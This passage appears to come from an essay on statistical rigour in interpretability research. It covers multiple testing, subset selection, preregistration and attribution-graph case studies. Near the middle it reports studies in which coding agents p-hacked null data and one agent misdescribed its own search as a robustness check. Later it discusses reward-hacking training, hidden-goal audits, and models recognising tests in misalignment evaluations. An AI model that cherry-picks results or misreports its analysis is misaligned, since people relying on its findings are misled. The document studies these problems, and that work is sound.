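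A held-out set loses its value if the researcher keeps returning to it. If they revise a rule after each failure and test it again, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level reaches 23% after five unrelated versions. Generating new prompts for each version doesn't change that figure, so the researcher has to report the failed versions too.

### Moving the cutoff

Many rules include a cutoff, such as "the head puts more than 0.4 of its attention on the first name". In a sweep, the researcher recalculates the result for a range of cutoffs and plots every result.

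Suppose a cutoff of 0.4 selects 100 prompts with a mean outcome of 0.34, and a cutoff of 0.38 selects 20 more. If the extra prompts average zero, the mean falls only to 0.28. A smooth curve of mean outcome against cutoff is therefore weak evidence for the subset, because subsets that share most of their prompts have similar means even if the effect is due to chance.

A sudden drop is more informative. For the mean to fall to 0.15, the 20 extra prompts would have to average −0.8. If outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, that average is 3.6 standard errors below zero. The most likely explanation is that somebody placed the cutoff just before a run of bad results.

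### An example with 12 properties

Suppose a researcher patches a head on 300 IOI prompts. The outcomes have a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.10, which is only 1.7 standard errors above zero. The researcher then splits the prompts by 12 properties, one at a time. The largest contrast is between the 100 prompts with an edible object, which have a mean of 0.34, and the other 200, which have a mean of −0.02.

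The difference is 0.36, with a standard error of √(1/100 + 1/200), or 0.1225. Dividing the difference by its standard error gives z = 2.94 and a p-value of 0.003. Multiplying the p-value by 12 to allow for the 12 tries raises it to about 0.04.

Testing only whether the edible prompts have a mean above zero would give a more impressive result (z = 3.4, p = 0.0007), but it wouldn't show that the effect is specific to edible objects.

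The researcher can also estimate the effect of the search directly:

1. Shuffle the 300 outcomes among the prompts, leaving the properties of each prompt unchanged.
2. Calculate the contrast for all 12 properties and keep the largest z, ignoring its sign.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and count how often the largest z is at least 2.94.

If the 12 properties are unrelated, the best z will be above 1.9 in half of the shuffles and at least 2.94 in about 4% of them, which agrees with the simple correction of multiplying the p-value by 12. When properties overlap, such as "edible" and "sold in a supermarket", the 12 tries are equivalent to fewer than 12 independent ones. Shuffling accounts for this, while the simple correction makes the p-value larger than it needs to be.

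As in any placebo test, each shuffle must repeat the whole search, so if the researcher also tried three metrics or several cutoffs, step 2 must include them. If a property varies within each prompt template, as edibility can, the researcher should shuffle outcomes within templates. If all prompts from a template have the same value of the property, the researcher should instead shuffle the property among templates. Otherwise, 20 prompts from one template will count as 20 separate pieces of evidence.

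Shuffling can't detect noise shared by the outcome and the property used to choose the subset. If that property were the model's confidence in the patched run, shuffling would break its link with the outcome, so the real data would show a much stronger result than the shuffled data even if the head did nothing.

So far, the edible subset is only a lead. A story to explain it is easy to find, since Zhang and colleagues showed that the object can affect GPT-2 small's answer. The researcher now writes down the rule and the predicted direction, then generates 300 new prompts, 100 of them with edible objects. Here are two ways the retest could turn out:

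| Prompts | Mean, edible | Mean, other | Difference | z | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery set | 0.34 | −0.02 | 0.36 | 2.94 | 0.003 |
| New prompts, contrast returns | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 2.45 | 0.014 |
| New prompts, contrast disappears | 0.08 | 0.11 | −0.03 | −0.24 | 0.81 |

If the contrast appears again, the p-value of 0.014 needs no correction, because the researcher tested one rule once, on data that were not used to choose it. A z of 2.45 is about 18 times as likely if the true difference is 0.36 as if there is no difference. The researcher can conclude that this head probably has a larger effect when the object is edible, at least in prompts of this kind.

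The size of the difference is still uncertain, since its 95% interval runs from 0.06 to 0.54. The new estimate of 0.30 is more trustworthy than the old one, which the search probably inflated. The researcher also can't claim that the head does nothing on the other prompts, because the interval for their mean runs from −0.14 to 0.14.

If the contrast disappears, the researcher should drop the claim about edible objects. The new result is about 150 times as likely if there is no difference as if the true difference is 0.36. The interval runs from −0.27 to 0.21, so a small difference is still possible, but the researcher no longer has good reason to expect one.

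Pooling the old and new prompts would be a mistake here, because all of the resulting difference comes from the prompts that suggested the rule. The pooled difference is 0.165 (p = 0.057), which a researcher might mistake for a trend.

However, the researcher didn't search for the overall mean. It is 0.10 in both sets, and over all 600 prompts it is 2.4 standard errors above zero. After the failed retest, the best summary is that the head may have a small effect that doesn't depend on whether the object is edible.

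A retest of this size would detect a true difference of 0.36 about 84% of the time, but a difference of 0.2 only 37%. Since a search tends to exaggerate differences, it makes sense to plan for a smaller one. With 3,000 new prompts, the researcher would almost certainly detect either difference, provided the templates are varied enough for the extra prompts to add information.

### How small a p-value should be

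Neel Nanda's *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* (2025) recommends tracking which analyses came before a claim and distrusting exploratory results that don't reach p < 0.001.

The edible contrast fails this test, with a p-value of 0.003. The difference would have had to be at least 0.40 to pass. But the flawed test that ignores the other 200 prompts gives a p-value of 0.0007, which passes easily, so the threshold helps only if the researcher applies it to the right comparison.

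A significance threshold of 0.001 doesn't suit every search. With 50 tries, it keeps the chance of any false positive at about 5%. But if a researcher tested all of the 2,000 or so rules that could be built from the attention heads in GPT-2 small, about two would pass by chance.

The successful retest has a p-value of 0.014, which is also above ICEMAN's strictest threshold of 0.005. Nanda advises against using 0.05 as the threshold even for planned tests, and cites a study of 103 attempts to replicate psychology findings. In that study, 74% of findings with an original p-value of 0.005 or less replicated, compared with 28% of those between 0.005 and 0.05.

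The way p-values behave explains some of this gap. When there is no effect, a p-value between 0.01 and 0.05 is four times as common as one below 0.01. When there is an effect and the study has an 80% chance of detecting it, a p-value below 0.01 is almost three times as common as one between 0.01 and 0.05. A p-value just under 0.05 is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

The 28% figure is probably too pessimistic for the edible subset, because published psychology findings often came from flexible analyses and this retest had a fixed rule. But it is still a good reason to run the larger retest, which takes very little effort.

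Nanda also recommends showing randomly selected examples, so that readers can see how typical the striking ones are. In the discovery set, the ten most striking edible prompts would all show a large effect. But about four of ten random edible prompts would have an outcome below zero, compared with about five of ten random prompts from the rest. Readers would see that the rule does little to predict the outcome of any single prompt. Random examples aren't needed for a claim that something happens at least once, because one trustworthy example is enough.

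A correct prediction can still come from a wrong explanation. Before seeing the key evidence in one of his own projects, Nanda predicted which algorithm a small network would use, and he felt very confident. Follow-up work found that the network was doing something else. Similarly, new prompts could confirm the contrast between edible and inedible objects even if the real cause is that the edible ones have shorter names.

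### Preregistration and the freedom to explore

Preregistration makes the dated record public. *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) describes it as registering a time-stamped study plan before collecting or accessing the data. One aim is to prevent HARKing ("hypothesizing after results are known"), in which researchers present a hypothesis they formed after seeing the data as if they had held it beforehand.

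Preregistration is much less established in machine learning than in psychology. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) mentions several workshops at major conferences that accepted only preregistered work. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) found that the word "preregistration" hardly appeared in the main archive of language-processing papers.

A common objection to fixed plans is that they hinder exploration, which interpretability depends on. In *How I Think About My Research Process*, Nanda (2025) writes that researchers often start a project without knowing the right questions, and he advises them to run many quick experiments at that stage and follow their curiosity. If they had to register a plan for each experiment, they would run far fewer.

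*Preregistering NLP Research* answers that researchers need to register only the study that tests a hypothesis, not the exploration that produced it. Nanda similarly separates the stage of a project for gaining information from the stage for testing specific hypotheses. In the example, the researcher could try 12 properties, or 1,200, as long as they fixed one rule and one test before generating new prompts.

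*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) raises an objection that this answer only partly addresses. If preregistered papers seem more trustworthy and are easier to publish, supervisors may steer their students towards confirming hypotheses instead of finding new ones, even though nobody requires it. This worry is reasonable in fields where a confirming study takes a year, but it is less serious when one takes an afternoon, because the same project can then include both finding hypotheses and confirming them.

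A psychologist who registers a plan before recruiting participants can't already know the result, but interpretability experiments are so easy to run that a researcher can run one first and register the plan afterwards. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) argues that traditional preregistration can't protect analyses that rely on language models, and proposes registering the analysis for the next model. Nobody outside the developer can test a rule on a model before it is released.

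Testing on a new model works less well for subset rules, because a rule that fails there may still be true of the old model. The split by name order, for instance, seems to be real in GPT-2 small but has little support in Llama and Qwen. A researcher who wants to test the old model could publish the plan and then ask somebody else to write the new templates.

Researchers can also register the search itself. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* suggests that a plan could state the selection method without stating what it will select. For example, a researcher could commit to trying 12 listed properties on the discovery set and testing the one with the largest contrast on the held-out set. The researcher could not then add a 13th property or change the test.

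### When an AI agent picks the analysis

Researchers increasingly leave data analysis to coding agents, which are language models that write and run code on their own. This makes it easy to try many subsets. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) gives the example of an agent that studies how a minimum wage affects jobs. The agent might report the result for teenagers rather than adults because the effect looks larger for teenagers.

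To measure how often agents do this, they simulated trials of an employment program with 2,000 participants and no effect on any outcome. The agent could choose the outcome, the follow-up time, the participants to include and the details of the regression. They prompted the agent for one "compelling, defensible finding", but also told it to explain its choice and discuss the finding's exploratory nature.

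GPT-6-Luna reported a p-value of 0.05 or less on 97 of 99 datasets. Claude Opus 5.5 did so 54% of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 88%. A test the researchers fixed beforehand would have produced such a p-value about 5% of the time. Some agents corrected their p-values for multiple tests, but this did not solve the problem because the list of tests they corrected for also depended on the data.

A human researcher can't forget the results and search again, but an agent can start afresh. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to estimate how strongly its choice depends on the result:

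1. Draw many random subsamples of the data.
2. Run the agent's original code on each one, and separate the favorable subsamples, where the p-value is at least as small as the original, from the rest.
3. Give subsamples of both kinds to fresh copies of the agent with the original prompt, and record how often they choose the same analysis.

The corrected p-value is the original one multiplied by

λ = (how often the agent chooses the analysis on favorable data) / (how often it chooses it overall)

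If the agent's choice doesn't depend on the result, λ is 1 and the p-value stays the same. In the simulated trials, the agents chose the original analysis again on 10.1% of favorable subsamples but on 0.3% of the others. The median λ was 19, which would turn a p-value of 0.01 into 0.19. With this correction, the test gave false positives on 5.1% of the datasets.

The team also gave GPT-6-Luna real survey data on immigration and support for welfare. The agent ran the same regression on six outcomes and chose the one with the clearest negative estimate (p = 0.0123), although in its log it described the extra regressions as a check rather than a search for a result. It chose that analysis again on 79 of 500 favorable subsamples and 32 of 500 others. This gives a λ of 2.42 and a corrected p-value of 0.03, so the finding survived, but the agent's description of its own choice was unreliable.

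Fixing the test in advance works better when the researcher knows what to look for. In simulations where the program raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, a pre-specified test detected the effect 79% of the time, compared with 50% for the corrected test. The correction also takes hundreds of agent runs and relies on the agent to report its analysis accurately. For 19 of the 99 datasets without an effect, no fresh copy chose the original analysis again, so no estimate was possible.

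Readers can't easily spot this kind of selection. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents opposing beliefs about a question, such as whether immigration reduces support for welfare. Each agent tried 100 analyses of the same data and reported one. The agents' conclusions tended to match their beliefs, even after the team shuffled the immigration data to remove any real relationship. But 86% of the 160 reports passed a review by another AI model. In 78% of a sample of 40 reports, at least two of three expert reviewers found no major error. The reviewers may well have been right about each analysis, since the bias came from how the agents searched and which result they picked.

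Results like these can become outdated quickly. Miao and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Gunsilius and colleagues got similar results from the same model. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, the assigned beliefs no longer had an influence. Yet GPT-6-Luna also found something significant in 97 of 99 datasets that contained no effects, so an agent that resists one kind of pressure may still be vulnerable to another.

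Other experiments have found less selection. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) told two agents to pick the defensible result that best matched the hypothesis. The share of significantly negative estimates rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for one agent and from 23.4% to 24.7% for the other, and the confidence intervals overlapped.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) followed agents through two AI research projects and found no sign that they had hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents dropped their initial, more marketable claims in favor of negative results, although seven of 11 people had expected p-hacking or cherry-picking. However, two projects are a small sample, and an agent can pick an analysis because of its result without misrepresenting anything. None of these studies measured how often agents choose subsets of prompts in interpretability work, so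 the rates may differ there.

### Checking someone else's paper

A reader usually sees only the final selection rule and the final numbers, so it helps to start by checking whether each filter has a reason that doesn't depend on the results. For example, a paper might exclude prompts with rare names because the model splits those names into several tokens, which is a good reason. Excluding prompts because the circuit is unstable on them fails this check, since it removes the failures. Even a sensible filter, such as keeping only correct answers, can favor prompts on which the model is confident, which is why Zhang and colleagues matched their prompts by margin.

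The threshold that defines the subset is also worth checking. People who set a cutoff in advance usually choose a round number, such as 0.5 or the top third. There may be a good reason for a cutoff of 0.42 or the top 37%, but the paper should give it, and preferably show how the result changes across a range of cutoffs. A round number is only mildly reassuring, because it could also have been picked after trying several.

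The paper should give the number of prompts that remain after every filtering step. A percentage alone isn't enough, since "the effect appears in 80% of templates" could mean four templates out of five. Three successive filters that each keep 70% of the prompts leave only 34% of them. If a later figure uses fewer prompts than an earlier one and the text doesn't explain why, there may be a filter that the paper doesn't mention.

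If the complement is missing, the reader can often reconstruct it:

complement mean = (overall mean − coverage × subset mean) / (1 − coverage)

In the example with edible objects, this gives (0.10 − ⅓ × 0.34) / ⅔, or −0.02. With the standard deviation and the number of prompts, the reader can then run the interaction test without access to the data. If the paper also leaves out the overall mean, the reader can't do either calculation or tell whether the effect is specific to the subset.

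The rule for choosing the subset should stay the same throughout the paper. If one experiment uses the top third of prompts and another uses the top quarter, each cutoff may have been chosen for its result. For preprints, the reader can also compare the current version with earlier ones. Authors may change the rule for good reasons, such as fixing a mistake or responding to reviewers. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of sycophancy in Gemini models, handles this well by listing what changed from the first version and why. Without such an explanation, the reader can reasonably count each version of the rule as another try. Correcting for four versions raises a p-value of 0.02 to about 0.08.

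If a paper's code is public and its prompts come from templates, a reader can run a stronger check than those above by generating new prompts and applying the published rule to them. The rule was published before the new prompts existed, so they could not have influenced it.

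## What a subset that holds up can support

A rule that passes on new prompts shows that the effect is real on at least some prompts, but the researcher still has to decide how much to claim. Nanda's *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* sorts claims by strength, and claims of different strengths need different evidence. The examples in the table use the head whose effect seemed to depend on edible objects.

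| Kind of claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Existence proof | The head affects the answer on at least one prompt | One trustworthy example |
| Narrow | The head has a larger effect in IOI prompts with an edible object | A fixed rule that passes on new prompts, compared with the complement |
| Systematic | The head usually helps the model choose the right name | An effect on most of a representative sample |
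| Guarantee | The head never matters without an edible object | More than any sample can provide |

The guide also lists hedged claims, such as "there is tentative evidence that X is true".

Testing a sample of prompts can't guarantee that a claim holds for all of them, because rare exceptions are easy to miss. If a claim fails on 1% of prompts, a random sample of 300 will contain no exceptions about 5% of the time.

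A hand-picked example can show that an effect exists, but it has to pass further tests. If a researcher patches an attention head on 300 prompts, the largest result will be about 2.9 standard deviations above zero even if the head does nothing. The researcher should therefore patch the prompt that gave the largest result again with, say, 50 new replacement sentences and see whether the effect remains.

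A subset that holds up normally supports a narrow claim, such as that an effect exists. An effect on 2% of prompts shows this as well as an effect on 90% of them, so a claim about the whole task also requires the subset to cover enough of the task.

### Stating the result in full

After the successful retest, a researcher might write: "This head helps GPT-2 small find the right name by checking whether the object is edible." That sentence covers every prompt, leaves out the complement, and describes a process ("checking") that the patching didn't test. A full statement gives the rule, its coverage, the effect inside the subset, the effect in the complement, and how the researcher found the rule:

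"On 300 new IOI prompts, patching this head lowered the logit difference by an average of 0.30 on the 100 prompts with an edible object and 0.00 on the other 200 (95% interval for the difference between these averages, 0.06 to 0.54). We found the edible-object rule by trying 12 properties on 300 earlier prompts, and fixed it before generating the new ones."

The coverage here is a third only because the researcher wrote the prompts that way. If 5% of the prompts in another dataset mention an edible object, the subset adds 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015 to the average effect there. A coverage figure therefore needs the name of its dataset.

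### One success in four

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku arrives at its answers to particular prompts. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that approximates the model's MLPs using 30 million features. For each prompt, they drew an attribution graph showing how the active features influence each other and the answer. The graph also contains uninterpretable error nodes, which stand for whatever the features fail to reproduce.

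The method gave the team satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published only successes, which they describe as existence proofs and a biased sample. To make each case more trustworthy, they tried to choose it before running any validation experiments, and they labeled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of changing them.

These precautions support the claim that the mechanisms exist. But the team chose which prompts to try, and "satisfying" is a judgment, so the quarter is not a coverage figure in the usual sense. The team lists kinds of prompts on which the method tends to fail, but the list is not a tested rule for predicting success on a new prompt. Even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

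Other measurements use sampled prompts but test different things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaced the MLPs of a smaller, 18-layer model with transcoder features. The resulting model predicted the same next token as the original in 50% of cases, which were sampled at random from those where the original was right but less than 80% confident, to filter out boring tokens. The 50% therefore applies to a clearly defined subset, but matching an output doesn't mean that a person can understand the graph.

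*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares transcoder designs on 100 randomly sampled prompts. With the best design, an average of 62% of the influence on the output ran through features instead of error nodes. That average could come from 100 similar graphs, or from a mix of nearly complete and nearly useless ones.

Later in 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organizations reported that other teams had reproduced many of the original findings. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, features for "Texas" helped the model connect Dallas to Austin, the state capital, although a direct path from Dallas to Austin was also active. In small models, the behaviors and mechanisms were often less exciting than in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

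The group also reported that error nodes often blocked attempts to trace important circuits. Even a complete graph describes only one prompt, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but doesn't directly show how it adds numbers in general. By then, people had made more than 7,000 graphs on a public website, but the group did not give a success rate for them.

Automation could help measure how often attribution graphs can be explained. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), a language model does the slow work of labeling a graph and grouping its features. The experiments cover one model and a limited set of tasks. If the method works more widely, researchers could annotate graphs for a thousand random prompts and report how many they can explain. They could also search those graphs for the most interesting ones, which would worsen the selection problem.

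### From one poem to many models

One case in the Claude 3.5 Haiku study has had unusually thorough follow-up. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing these features and adding one for "green" changed the ending only when the team did it at the line break. They concluded that the model had planned its rhyme.

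"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports features for planned words in about half of the poems investigated. The researchers also added a feature for a different word in a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with that word in 70% of cases. This is better evidence about poems in general than the rabbit example, because nobody picked the 25 poems for their results. If each poem counts once, the 95% interval is about 52% to 88%.

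"Language models plan their rhymes" would be a systematic claim, and tests on other models give mixed support for it.

| Study | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models, 1 to 32 billion parameters | Changing activations at the end of the first line changes the rhyme, even in small models |
| *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* | Qwen3 family | Changing rhyme features changes the rhyme in models with 8 to 14 billion parameters |
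| *Where's the Plan?* | Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma families | In Qwen3 and Llama 3, only the largest model shows clear signs of a plan at the line break |
| Jacopin | Four open models, 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters | No sign of a plan at the line break |

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) set out to replace "a small number of persuasive examples" with datasets and measurements. For each model and pair of rhymes, they used the layer and position where their intervention worked best. One candidate position was the last word of the first line. Changing the activations there might only change which sound the model looks up when it needs a rhyme, so an effect at that position may not show that the model has already chosen a word.

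They have separate evidence that the model prepares for the rhyme. When they removed the first line and the final word, the models still completed the second line with the right rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words must lead towards it. However, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) finds that Qwen3 models choose a rhyme ahead of time but don't write towards it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes to predict the rhyme from activations. Such probes can show that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

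Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, replaced the entire activation at the line break with one from a poem that rhymed differently. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. He rightly calls this a boundary condition, not a refutation. Failures in small models are evidence against a claim about language models in general, but they can't disprove an example in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

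### What the subset teaches about the rest

A subset that holds up shows where a mechanism operates, and the rest of the data suggests what to test next. If the model performs equally well on the rest, either something else produces the behavior there or the measurement missed the mechanism.

For example, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why half the poems had no planned-word features. The transcoder may lack features for the planned words, or the model may not always plan. Replacing the whole activation, as Jacopin did, could help distinguish these explanations because it doesn't depend on a transcoder. A researcher with access to Claude 3.5 Haiku could try this on the poems with planned-word features and on those without. If the rhyme changed equally often in both groups, the transcoder probably missed some plans. If it changed only in the poems with planned-word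 features, the model probably plans only some of the time.

The complement can also show what a feature responds to. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied another model, trained to exploit the known biases of a reward model, which scores answers during training. One feature representing these biases was active in all 100 short prompts formatted as a conversation with an assistant, but in only one of the same 100 prompts without that formatting. The first result alone would fit a feature that is always active. Together, the results indicate that training had tied the biases to the assistant's role. The one unformatted prompt that activated the feature, a request for a poem about Paris, was related to one of the biases.

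A subset can also show that the overall average describes none of the examples. If a patch has an effect of 0.6 on a third of the prompts and zero on the rest, its average effect is 0.2. That average is still useful for predicting the patch's total effect on the same mixture of prompts.

### Recognizing the subset in advance

To use a finding in practice, someone has to know whether a new input belongs to the subset before seeing the result. A rule such as "prompts the model answers correctly" can work in a study, where the correct answers are known, but not in a monitor used to judge whether an answer can be trusted.

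Suppose auditors are checking a model for hidden goals, and there is a 20% chance that it has a dangerous one. Their method would reveal such a goal in a quarter of cases and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance of a dangerous goal falls only to 16%. If the auditors could tell in advance that this was a case where the method detects 90% of such goals, the same result would lower the chance to about 2%. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues think their own method would very likely miss important computations, so finding no problem should change an auditor's mind only a little.

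An imperfect rule for recognizing the subset also loses much of its value when the subset is small. Suppose 50 of 1,000 prompts belong to the subset, and a classifier flags 45 of them but also flags 10% of the rest. Only about a third of the 140 flagged prompts then belong to the subset. If a correction helps on the subset but does harm elsewhere, applying it to every flagged prompt could easily make the model worse overall.

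### The dispute over hand-picked cases

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, criticized hand-picked examples in interpretability in 2023, before attribution graphs appeared. He accepts that examples help build intuition, but objects to papers that rest their argument on a series of chosen examples without accounting for how many the researchers examined. To illustrate, he compared the clear images that introduce a well-known study of image-recognition neurons with more typical images of the same kind, which were much harder to interpret. He also points out that researchers can choose the task itself because it gives good results.

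Casper's strongest argument applies even if every published example is correct. When researchers judge methods by their best cases, they will develop methods with better best cases, while safety depends on the average and worst ones. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues admitted that only a quarter of their attempts succeeded, which helps readers judge the method but doesn't remove this incentive. Reporting results on randomly sampled prompts would do more to reduce it. Casper's criticism is weaker against existence proofs, since a well-tested example remains valid however many failures the researchers left out.

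In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, Olah and Jermyn defend chosen examples by arguing that interpretability is a young field whose researchers don't yet know what to measure. They cite Anscombe's quartet, four very different datasets with the same mean, standard deviation and correlation, to show that an average can hide most of what matters. In one of their own projects, the summary statistics for a new training method looked promising until they inspected the features.

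Some researchers trust an observation when it has so much structure that neither chance nor the instrument could have produced it. When Robert Hooke saw cells through a microscope in the 17th century, the discovery would have been convincing even if he had looked at hundreds of dull objects first. This argument works for patterns that are extremely unlikely to arise by chance. If a researcher looks at 1,000 unrelated candidates, a pattern with a one-in-a-million chance in each has about a 0.1% chance of appearing at least once, while a pattern with a 1% chance in each will appear about ten times on average. Most subset findings are closer to the 1% case. The contrast between edible and inedible objects had a p-value of 0.003 before any correction, so it needed a retest.

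Structure can also come from somewhere other than the model. Olah and Jermyn admit that it is very easy to fool oneself. Their example is saliency maps, which highlight the important parts of an image and can look highly structured mainly because the image is. Researchers can check for this with a placebo test on random networks. Even a real pattern may hold on only some of the data. One BERT neuron seemed to respond to questions about songs until researchers tried other texts.

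Nanda's team at Google DeepMind argues in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that researchers can make useful progress without a complete explanation if they test their ideas on an objective task. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, its rate of misaligned behavior fell to 0%, but the model had also become better at recognizing tests. Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, and the rate rose to about 8%. They understood little of what was happening inside the model, and their best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts.

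Testing an explanation on a task can show that it sounds good but predicts nothing. But the task can also be too easy, as in an example from Nanda's team of a lie detector that does well on a benchmark by catching statements such as "I should lie now" but misses strategic deception. Success on a task therefore supports a claim only about cases like those in the test, and the researcher still needs to know how closely real use resembles them.

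The choice of vector can also bias the result. According to Google DeepMind, several vectors stopped Claude Sonnet 4.5 from mentioning that it was being tested, but did not lead it to attempt blackmail in the test scenarios. If researchers tried many vectors and kept the one that produced the most misbehavior, they would overestimate the rate of misbehavior. Nanda's team warns against this and recommends choosing a vector by how well it suppresses awareness of the test. Even then, the vector may cause misbehavior as a side effect. Adding random vectors of the same strength would show how much of the change comes simply from disturbing the model.
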